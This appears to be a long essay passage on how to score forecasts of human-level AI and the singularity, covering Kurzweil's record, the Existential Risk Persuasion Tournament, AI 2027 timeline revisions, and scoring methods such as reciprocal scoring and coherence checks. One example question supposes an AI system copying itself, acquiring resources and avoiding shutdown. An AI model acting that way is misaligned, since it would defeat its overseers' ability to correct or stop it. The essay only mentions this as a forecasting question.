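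Honest graders can give the same forecaster very different scores, depending on how they treat doubtful predictions. Suppose that of 100 predictions, 20 are plainly right, 30 are plainly wrong and 50 are late, partly right or vague. A grader who counts the 50 doubtful ones as wrong gives a score of 20%, one who counts them as right gives 70%, and one who leaves them out gives 40%.

Some of Kurzweil's claims leave little room for leniency. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would rise by more than a year every year within a decade. It was actually rising by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and it never came close to the rate he predicted. By 2016 he had moved the date for reaching that rate to 2029.

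The share of predictions that came true also ignores how difficult they were. The same outside grader gave 100% to the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bets against other people's rash predictions. Probabilities would solve this problem, but Kurzweil seldom gives any. If a grader treats each flat assertion as a claim of certainty, the Brier score is the share of predictions that failed. That share is 0.14 by Kurzweil's count and 0.93 by the outside grader's. Someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25, so Kurzweil did better than that by his own count and worse by the outside grader's.

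His failed predictions count more against the 2045 forecast when they rest on the same assumption. In many of them, he assumed that growth in some technology would keep accelerating, and he derived the 2045 date by assuming the same about computing. A wrong guess about a gadget would count much less.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, looked for patterns across forecasters in a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

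The experts' dates often differed by fifty years. About a third of the experts (21 of 62) expected human-level AI in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found it was wrong, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

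They had expected experts to do badly, because people develop good judgement on tasks they repeat often and get quick feedback on, while someone who forecasts human-level AI may never find out whether the forecast was right.

These results only cover predictions made up to about 2012. They are good evidence that expertise didn't help people agree on a date, but weaker evidence that any particular date is wrong. Someone who said "in about twenty years" in 1960 and someone who said it in 2010 may both have been guessing, but only the first has failed. Predictions made in 2010 for 16 to 25 years ahead fall due between 2026 and 2035, dates that many forecasters now consider realistic, though a prediction that comes true may still have been a lucky guess.

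Reducing each forecast to one year also removes the hedge. Armstrong's procedure turns Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 into 2017, so his forecast would count as a failure even though the range has four years left.

### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

A forecaster who knows only how often it rains can be perfectly calibrated by giving that frequency as the probability every day. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) proves that a forecaster can become well calibrated in the long run without knowing anything about the weather, even if an opponent controls it and tries to make the forecaster fail.

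Suppose the forecaster states a probability of rain each day and then finds out whether it rained. The opponent knows the forecaster's method. If the method has no element of chance, the opponent can work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, and keep it dry otherwise. The forecasts will then be very badly calibrated.

The forecaster can counter the opponent by choosing at random between two neighbouring forecasts. Suppose it has rained too often on days with a 30% forecast and too seldom on days with a 40% forecast. If it rains today, a 40% forecast would improve the forecaster's record and a 30% forecast would worsen it. If it stays dry, the reverse is true. The forecaster can set the odds of picking each forecast so that the expected gain and loss roughly cancel, whatever the opponent does.

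There is always either a forecast whose record is already good enough or a neighbouring pair like this one, because it can't have rained too seldom on days with a 0% forecast or too often on days with a 100% forecast. Somewhere in between, the error has to change direction. The forecaster uses only their own past record, yet the accumulated errors grow much more slowly than the number of days, and the average error shrinks until it is about as small as the spacing between the forecasts.

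Better tests don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008), the economists Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni considered tests that use only past forecasts and outcomes. If such a test is unlikely to fail someone who knows the true probabilities, someone who knows nothing can also make forecasts that are very likely to pass. Some other tests can catch the ignorant forecaster, but they require forecasts conditional on events that haven't happened yet.

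Singularity forecasters probably aren't using this trick, because it requires a long series of forecasts with quick results. But it shows that someone who hedges can be well calibrated without knowing anything. Lehner and colleagues trusted calibration more than the other measures because the choice of which forecasts to publish distorted it less. That is reasonable for published documents, but good calibration isn't enough to identify an expert.

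Comparing forecasters on the same questions is a better test. In *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a test can identify that person by comparing how much probability each gave to what happened, unless their forecasts are nearly the same. The other remedy is to ask forecasters what they would believe if some milestone arrived and if it didn't.

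### A tournament on human extinction

A forecaster's knowledge of next year may not extend to 2045. The best attempt to check this so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged the groups, and everyone could argue and revise their forecasts again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. When an outcome was too far off to reward accuracy, they were rewarded partly for predicting what other forecasters would say.

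The discussion did little to reduce the disagreement between experts and superforecasters. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results from the group that ran the tournament. Both sides had underestimated AI. The table shows how much probability they gave to what actually happened on three sets of test questions and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students:

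| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results aren't independent, because anyone who expected slow progress in AI would have been surprised by all of them. Multiplying their likelihood ratios, with each group treated as a single forecaster, would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but this would overstate the evidence. If the results amount to a single surprise, the ratio still favours the experts on the pace of AI, but it is closer to what each question gives separately, which is between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

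Over all the questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. A singularity would break with earlier trends, so a good record on questions like these is little evidence that someone would foresee one. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but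 it didn't clearly beat assuming that the trend would continue.

The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither sceptics nor people worried about extinction can claim that the best forecasters in the tournament favoured their view.

This doesn't prove that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions. There were only 38 questions, many of them related, and the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations. With groups this similar in accuracy, a real link between skill and beliefs about risk would be hard to see. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

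Later forecasts of AI progress were mostly too low as well. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and that experts had done somewhat better. He included his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but it seems to have solved one in September 2026.

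According to Todd, the leaders of AI companies were the main group that expected too much, though only by a little. When a chief executive promised something within six months, readers would have done well to expect it in six to eighteen months.

The record for 2025 alone is more mixed. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts were about right on two tests and fairly close on two more, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skill.

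These errors should reduce confidence in the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, to the extent that it depended on expecting slow progress. The estimate may also have depended on doubts that powerful AI would kill everyone, and better scores in mathematics don't settle whether it would.

### Finding questions that would change people's minds

Most questions about next year's AI have little to do with why people disagree about what AI will do by the end of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs the most.

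A simple way to compare such questions is to calculate how much each would change someone's estimate on average. Suppose a worried person puts AI risk at 20%, and the question is whether independent evaluators will find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. She gives this a 25% chance and says her estimate would rise to 32% if it happened and fall to 16% if it didn't. These numbers are consistent with her present estimate, since 0.25 × 32 + 0.75 × 16 = 20. On average, the answer would change her estimate by 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4 = 6 percentage points. A question about the price of AI subscriptions might change it by a tenth of a point, so a correct forecast would provide almost no evidence about her view of AI risk.

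Forecasters can link several such questions in a *conditional tree*. The first question resolves soon, and each possible answer leads to another question that resolves later. Each branch ends with a probability for the distant event, given the answers along that branch. The forecaster has therefore said in advance what they would believe in many futures, most of which won't happen. Olszewski and Sandroni found that forecasts of this kind are needed to catch someone who knows nothing.

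In *Conditional Trees* (2024), the institute's Tegan McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions this way. Eight superforecasters then estimated how each answer would affect their view of human extinction by 2100. On average, the questions for 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular questions about AI on two forecasting websites. Eight people is a small sample, and the measure relies on their predictions of how their own views would change. Their views may not change as predicted, but others will be able to check.

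The study of 22 people also found that even good questions may settle little of the disagreement. Neither side moved much towards the other, and the participants expected one of the best questions for 2030 to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The two sides were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm in that time, such as extinction or a major fall in population, and the worried group gave 40%. So they disagreed mostly about how soon such harm could happen, which makes questions about the pace of AI a reasonable place to look for evidence, even if no single answer decides the matter.

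### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project is unusual in publishing dated forecasts of something very like a singularity and revising them in public. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI automating all programming and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027. By the time it was published, its authors' median forecasts were later than 2027. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's contributors, says that Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario. It adds that other team members had later dates and that readers should treat the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

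A scenario without probabilities can't get a Brier score, but its predicted pace can be compared with what happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on the things they could measure was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the forecast of $18 billion. The scenario had scores on a programming test rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but they reached only 74.5%.

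Lifland and Kokotajlo graded themselves, as Kurzweil did, but they published their predictions and rulings in a spreadsheet that anyone can check. Their results depend heavily on what is counted. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raises the pace of progress from about 65% to 75% of the predicted pace. On the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, progress was at 104% of the pace in their model but only 66% of the pace in their original published graph, which contained a mistake. The average also obscures how much AI speeds up research on AI, the measure that matters most for a singularity. A critic calculated from the project's figures that this measure was at only 17% of the predicted level.

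The project's forecasts first moved later and then earlier. Eli Lifland's median for AI that can outdo top experts at virtually everything went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in January 2026. In the spring of 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved their dates for automated programming more than a year earlier. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved those dates slightly earlier again and changed the method. The forecasters had been extrapolating the length of tasks that AI could do, but nobody knew what length would amount to a fully automated programmer. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds programmers up. That seems sensible, but changing the method makes successive forecasts harder to compare.

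The biggest revision came on 10 November 2026, after METR reported a roughly twofold speedup at Anthropic, most of it due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their fastest forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a multiplier that high by November.

If the 1.7 figure is right, the forecast was badly wrong. A forecaster who gives a 4% chance to something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.92. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speedup of 1.3, which would make AI's contribution smaller and the forecast much less wrong. Either way, readers can see the error only because the project published a number.

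They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. This roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Five simple extrapolations and a version of their main model put the AI researcher's arrival between February 2027 and mid-2028. These six results aren't independent, because several rely on the same recent information from Anthropic, and the main model kept only the scenarios that matched METR's estimates.

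The economist Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings, but he thinks people are now reading too much into them. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that faster research at an AI company is evidence that AI can automate AI research, but not that superintelligence will follow. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often accept that AI research can be automated. They doubt that this will lead to superintelligence, for example because AI would need data from other fields that takes time to collect, so METR's report would not change their minds. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the speedup.

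The end of 2027 will provide a better test. Suppose one forecaster gives a 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything by then, and a sceptic gives 5%. If it does, the odds favouring the forecaster's view over the sceptic's rise thirteenfold (0.65 ÷ 0.05). If it doesn't, they fall to a little over a third of what they were (0.35 ÷ 0.95). That would count substantially against the forecaster's view without refuting it, and would count much less against the view of a colleague who had said 35%.

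The test works only if somebody decides what would fulfill the forecast. Whether AI beats experts at "virtually all" tasks will be open to argument, and a company may never face the choice that would show whether it *would* rather do without its human researchers. The condition about a deliberate slowdown could matter even more, because Lifland and colleagues are urging AI companies to pause or slow down. If the companies do so, 2027 could pass without a test of the forecast.

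## Judging forecasters when no outcome will be available

At the end of 2027, people will be able to partly check the AI Futures Project's forecasts, but not forecasts for 2045 or 2100, and no one will ever be able to grade a forecast of human extinction. Anyone who wants to judge these forecasters now has to compare their answers with something that already exists, such as other people's forecasts or their own answers to other questions.

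### Paying people to predict one another

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit people with strong forecasting records and split them into teams that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. If forecasters expect the other team to study the question carefully, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same.

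Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing may settle on an answer that takes less work. Suppose three forecasters have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. All three win a large prize if their answers match, and nobody wins anything otherwise. If all three say 0, anyone who switches to 500 million loses the prize. The same is true of switching if they all say 100 million or all say 500 million, so each shared answer is an equilibrium, meaning that no one can gain by changing their answer alone. The organiser can't reject the lazy answers without knowing which answer is the careful one.

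Karger and colleagues add assumptions to single out 500 million. They assume that at least one forecaster always does the hard work, and that the prize is large enough to make it worthwhile. The other two know that such a person is taking part, though they needn't know who it is. Everyone who works hard also expects other hard workers to reach the same answer. Nobody can then win by saying 0, because the forecaster who does the work will never give that answer.

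This argument has a gap. If the other two both say 0, neither can win by working harder alone, since all three answers have to match. The version with teams has a similar problem, because one conscientious person among twelve hardly moves the median. Forecasters have to expect most of the other team to work hard, which is a good reason to recruit only people with strong records. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out that if weak forecasters are included, good ones will expect them to give a weak answer and so will give the same answer themselves.

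Forecasters may also care about being right. Suppose a forecaster's own estimate is *t*, she expects the other team's median to be *m*, and she wants to report a number *f* that keeps this total low:

*a* × (*f* − *t*)² + *b* × (*f* − *m*)²

Her best report is (*a* × *t* + *b* × *m*) ÷ (*a* + *b*), where *t* is her own estimate, *m* is the estimate she expects from the others, *a* is how much she cares about the truth and *b* is how much she cares about the prize. If she expects the others to agree with her, *t* and *m* are equal and she reports what she believes. But suppose she gives a singularity by 2045 a 10% chance, expects the other team to say 2%, and cares four times as much about the prize as about the truth. She should then report (10 + 4 × 2) ÷ 5 = 3.6%, and a bigger prize would move her report closer to 2%. This conflict doesn't arise in Karger and colleagues' model, where a bigger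 prize only makes people work harder, because they assume that everyone's information is correct on average.

### Two tests of the method

In the first study, 1,284 people recruited online predicted ten quantities for 30 June 2021, less than four weeks ahead, including the oil price, the temperature in New York and the number of new Covid-19 cases in India. For each, they gave a middle estimate and four others showing how far off it might be. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes under ordinary Brier scoring, another competed for the same prizes by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and the control group knew that a lottery would decide who won.

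| Group | People | Median error, middle estimates | Median error, all five estimates | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Lower values mean more accurate forecasts. The errors are in standard deviations from the control group's average. The control group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasters raised that average.

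Both scored groups beat the control group. On the middle estimates, the small gap between the two scored groups could easily be chance (*p* = 0.40). On all five estimates, Brier scoring did slightly better, and chance is a less likely explanation (*p* = 0.03).

The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that the experiment wasn't quite a test of reciprocal scoring, because participants were trying to match a separate expert panel rather than another group like their own. The instructions also told them that superforecasters are very accurate, so the best way to win was to be accurate. They seem to have followed this advice without learning to predict the panel's forecasts. Their median forecast for new cases in India was about 122,000, compared with 118,000 under Brier scoring and 75,000 from the panel. The prize probably worked by getting people to try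 harder. Participants also had a link to past data for every question, whereas no such data exist for a singularity.

In the second study, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated in August 2020 how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under current policy and under each of 13 alternatives (eleven single measures and two bundles). Nobody could ever settle these questions, because the government was not going to try all 13 alternatives nationwide in the same year.

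The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Together they expected a bundle of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths that year, about 48,000. They expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to prevent none in 2020.

Only the forecasts for current policy could be compared with anything like an outcome, and they were much too low. The forecasters' median for 2020 was about 285,000 deaths, and the country reported just under 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, and the country had reported almost 317,000 by late September. They had given only a 5% chance to more than 300,000 deaths in the whole year. So two teams can agree closely on the effects of policies while sharing a large error about the disease itself. Their ranking of the policies could still be right, since a ranking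 doesn't depend on the total.

Later research partly supports the ranking. Karger and colleagues cite a study of 114 European regions that also found that banning large gatherings was among the least effective measures. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single measure. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten thought the ranking was mostly reasonable, but wouldn't have been too impressed by a perfect match with the best published study, because the forecasters could have copied that study.

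### What a forecaster loses by knowing more

Suppose an employee of an AI company has seen confidential results that make a singularity look much more likely. If the other team hasn't seen them, she will lose money by using them in her forecast. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams miss very little. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

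That is a good answer for their example, an untranslated article in an uncommon language. But if each person has only a 1% chance of finding the information, the whole team will miss it 60% of the time, and the chance of finding a company's secrets may be zero. Whoever finds the information also has to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

The same incentive preserves shared biases. A forecaster who thinks the other team is too sceptical about AI has a reason to move towards that team's answer, even though they believe it is wrong. Karger and colleagues reply that this stops being worthwhile if every participant has a record of good calibration. In their anonymous survey of their Covid forecasters, 12 of the 19 who answered in full said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, which differed from their real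 belief by about 15% on average. Four people said they had suspected the other group of leaning in some direction.

These figures are fairly reassuring about the forecasters' honesty, but honest forecasters could all be wrong. Someone who correctly predicts that the other team will say 0.38% gets full marks whether the true risk is 0.01% or 40%. The forecasters' track records don't rule out a shared error either, because they come from questions about the near future, and superforecasters have underestimated even near-term progress in AI.

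Collusion and laziness are easier to deal with. Two friends on opposite teams could agree on a number beforehand, so organisers can hide who is on which team and compare each person with several teams instead of one. To discourage laziness, they can require everybody to contribute to the discussion and have outside judges award prizes for the best explanations.

The method assumes that working harder brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to predict one another. Narayanan and Kapoor question both assumptions in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They doubt the first for AI extinction because there is so little evidence to find. The second became doubtful once the 2022 tournament's medians were published. In the next tournament, forecasters can start from 3% or 0.38% and make small adjustments, much as they could all say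 100 million after a quick search. Estimates might then converge over the years without anyone having learned anything. Organisers could ask about new events without published medians, but forecasters could often guess the new answers from the old ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring where researchers could compare the two, but they deny that it provides a reference class or exposes people who exaggerate tiny risks. It could even hide the exaggeration, because if everyone on the other team refuses to go below 1%, a forecaster who also refuses will get an excellent score.

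Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, concede that predicting opinions is a "silver standard", less solid than predicting events. They would trust it only where it makes estimates steadier, reduces bias or helps to predict things that people can check. They suggest asking every long-range question twice, once about what will happen and once about what other forecasters will say. Organisers can grade the second answer within days and keep the first for later researchers, who can then find out how well accuracy about opinions predicts accuracy about events.

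The 2022 tournament has started such a record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a plan to compare participants' accuracy on questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050. The 2050 comparison will come five years after Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

### Did the best predictors of their peers worry less?

In that tournament, the participants who were best at predicting one another's long-range forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The Forecasting Research Institute published these medians for AI, where a catastrophe means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years:

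| Risk from AI by 2100 | All superforecasters | Best fifth of superforecasters | All AI experts | Best fifth of AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

The best fifth of superforecasters is 16 people, and the best fifth of AI experts is only five.

These results favour the sceptics if predicting peers is a sign of good judgement about the distant future. But the superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may just know each other's views.

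People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone with unusual views will predict the group badly even if those views are right. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about the long run. Their own forecasts were also particularly extreme for the long run, but not for the short run. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for confirmation when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. This tendency to project one's own views can't explain everything, though, because the superforecasters who predicted best were not just those nearest the middle, and their median forecast for extinction was less than a quarter of the median for superforecasters as a group.

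The Forecasting Research Institute cites evidence that people who predict their peers well are also more accurate on short-range questions. But accuracy on the 38 questions the institute has graded was not linked to beliefs about long-run risk. People who predicted their peers well may therefore have given low risk estimates for some reason other than general accuracy, such as knowing the superforecasters.

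### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for agreeing. *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), by Drazen Prelec of MIT, proposes a method that lets a minority answer win. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than people predicted.

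The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a small piece of evidence about what others think. Someone who believes a singularity is coming will usually give a higher estimate than a sceptic of how many people share that belief. Both should therefore expect their own honest answer to be more common than people predict on average.

Suppose 100 people say whether there will be a singularity by 2100. Thirty say yes, and each of them predicts that 40% will say yes. Seventy say no, and each of them predicts that 20% will say yes. Prelec uses the geometric mean of the predictions, which is 24.6% for "yes" and 73.4% for "no". The score for an answer is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share:

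- "Yes" earns ln(0.30 ÷ 0.246) = 0.20.
- "No" earns ln(0.70 ÷ 0.734) = −0.05.

Everyone also loses points for mistakes in their predicted shares. If both parts of the score have equal weight, the believers lose 0.02 and the sceptics lose 0.03, which leaves the believers with about 0.18 and the sceptics with about −0.08.

A sceptic would not have expected to do better by lying. Before seeing the results, she thought only 20% would say yes and that believers would predict a higher share, so she expected "yes" to be less common than predicted.

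Prelec's method is designed to reward honest answers, and Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which it made people more honest in online surveys. Its link with accuracy depends on somebody knowing the answer. For example, many people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know that it is Harrisburg often expect others to get it wrong, so "Harrisburg" is a more common answer than people predict. Prelec and two colleagues later used this pattern to pick out correct answers that most people had missed. But nobody has that kind of knowledge about whether a singularity is coming, and the believers in the example would win even if a singularity were impossible.

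They could also cheat. If all 30 had agreed to predict that only 20% would say yes, their answer would have looked more surprising, and their total would have risen from 0.18 to 0.38. The method works best when people can't coordinate, but the people most confident about the singularity often know one another.

### Using the crowd as a stand-in for the outcome

A simpler method is to score each forecast by its distance from a crowd's average, with no need for anyone to predict what others will say. The reasoning comes from the Brier score. If an event has a true probability *q*, a forecaster who says *p* has an expected score of

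(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term is the same for everybody, so the forecaster closest to *q* has the best expected score. A proxy score replaces *q* with the crowd's estimate.

That works well if the crowd is about right, but it can favor the worse forecaster if the crowd is far off. Suppose the true chance of an event is 60% and the crowd says 20%. A forecaster who says 60% gets a proxy score of 0.16, and one who says 10% gets 0.01, where lower is better. Their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.49, so the first forecaster is better despite having the worse proxy score.

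A more elaborate version tries to correct for the crowd's mistakes. It takes a peer's answer, yes or no, as a noisy substitute for the outcome. If peers are wrong 20% of the time in either direction, the corrected score is

(0.8 × score if the peer is right − 0.2 × score if the peer is wrong) ÷ 0.6

On average, a surrogate score, which is computed without the outcome, equals the score the forecaster would have got from the real outcome. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) reports a test with more than 1,000 people who had predicted over 100 geopolitical events in six months. Their surrogate scores came close to their real Brier scores.

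The 20% is hard to estimate. Researchers can estimate it from how often peers agree across many similar questions, if peers make their mistakes independently. But a singularity is one question, and people who are wrong about it may well be wrong for the same reasons.

Other evidence for using peers in this way is good, but it also comes from questions with known answers. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used peer-based scores to weight each forecaster. Across 14 sets of human forecasts, this made the combined forecasts more accurate than existing methods did. According to the newsletter Telling the Future, whose author took part in the original superforecasting tournament, separating skilled forecasters from lucky ones takes about 100 resolved questions, and scoring people against one another is almost as effective as using real results.

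Forecasters can game a proxy score by guessing what the crowd will say and repeating it. A forecaster who notices something the crowd has missed will lose points, as under reciprocal scoring. So a proxy score is a reasonable way to filter out careless forecasters but a poor way to find the rare person who is right when most people are wrong.

### Checking whether the probabilities fit together

Coherence tests check whether one person's answers obey the rules of probability, so they don't need a crowd. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a singularity by 2045 and a 14% chance of one by 2040, the two answers can't both be right, because any singularity by 2040 is also one by 2045.

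The size of the mistake can be measured in money. If the forecaster is willing to bet at these odds, an opponent can make her lose at least $4 whatever happens. The opponent buys a ticket from her for $10 that pays $100 if there is a singularity by 2045, and sells her one for $14 that pays $100 if there is one by 2040. This puts the opponent $4 ahead at once. If a singularity comes by 2040, the two payouts cancel out. If it comes between 2041 and 2045, she owes the opponent another $100.

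The check that revealed the sceptic's inconsistent odds on a 2030 milestone also works on the answers of 78 superforecasters who completed a survey after the 2022 tournament. Their median chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, but it rose to 1% if AI able to replace human labour cheaply existed by 2070. One person who held both beliefs could give such AI at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by 2070, because 1% of any higher chance is more than 0.225%. Someone who now thinks its arrival by then is 80% likely, and still accepts the 1%, has to put the total risk at 0.8% or more. This is only a rough check on the group, because medians can be inconsistent even when each person's answers are consistent, and the two questions defined extinction slightly differently.

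Researchers have used similar tests on language models, which can answer thousands of related questions. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr found that GPT-4 sometimes predicted that a sports record would get worse and then better again, though a record can only improve. Paleka and other colleagues then measured incoherence by how much an opponent could win by betting against a model's forecasts. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), they report that more coherent models also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. They also published questions that resolve by 2028, which can be used to test whether the link holds over a longer period.

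Christopher Karvetski and colleagues found in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013) that giving more weight to people whose probability estimates were more coherent improved the combined forecast. *Telling the Future* describes a recent test of forecasting skill that includes tasks such as revising a probability after new evidence. Scores on those tasks and other puzzles accounted for about 40% of the differences in people's forecasting performance elsewhere. Adding real forecasting questions raised this to more than 60%. The test was better at spotting the worst forecasters than the best.

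Coherence probably works in much the same way. Arithmetic errors are a sign of careless thinking, but avoiding them doesn't show that a forecaster knows about AI. A person who gives a singularity zero probability in every year is coherent, and so is one who is certain it will happen next week. Forecasters can also pass a coherence test by putting their answers in a spreadsheet and adjusting them until they are consistent. Organisers can make that harder by spreading related questions over several weeks and changing the wording, although a forecaster who keeps good notes would still pass.

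### Grading the reasons

Readers can also examine the reasons behind a forecaster's number. They can check whether the forecaster has stated grounds that could turn out to be false, named what would defeat the forecast, and recorded each change of mind with the reason for it. Chalmers listed disasters, disinclination and active prevention as things that would defeat his forecast. The AI Futures Project records its changes of mind and the reasons for them.

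Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) provides some evidence that styles of reasoning matter. Experts who drew on many ideas and qualified their claims predicted political events better than those who explained everything with one big idea. In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found that people who changed their forecasts often and by small amounts were more accurate than those who made rare, large changes. Both results come from questions that people could check within a few years. New evidence kept arriving in these studies, whereas a forecaster of the singularity may go a long time without seeing any that justifies a revision.

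The organisers of the 2022 tournament tried to reward good reasons by offering prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This is a better aim than persuasiveness alone, but they could measure gains in accuracy only on questions with outcomes.

Some of the reasons in the teams' written explanations are easier to check than others. Some forecasters argued that AI progress had recently been faster than predicted, which anyone can check. Others argued that millions of people live in places so remote that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them, or that AI might look for resources in space instead. It is hard to name an observation before 2100 that would count much against these ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations and concluded that the forecasters were mostly speculating in the same way as anyone else who talks about superintelligent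 AI.

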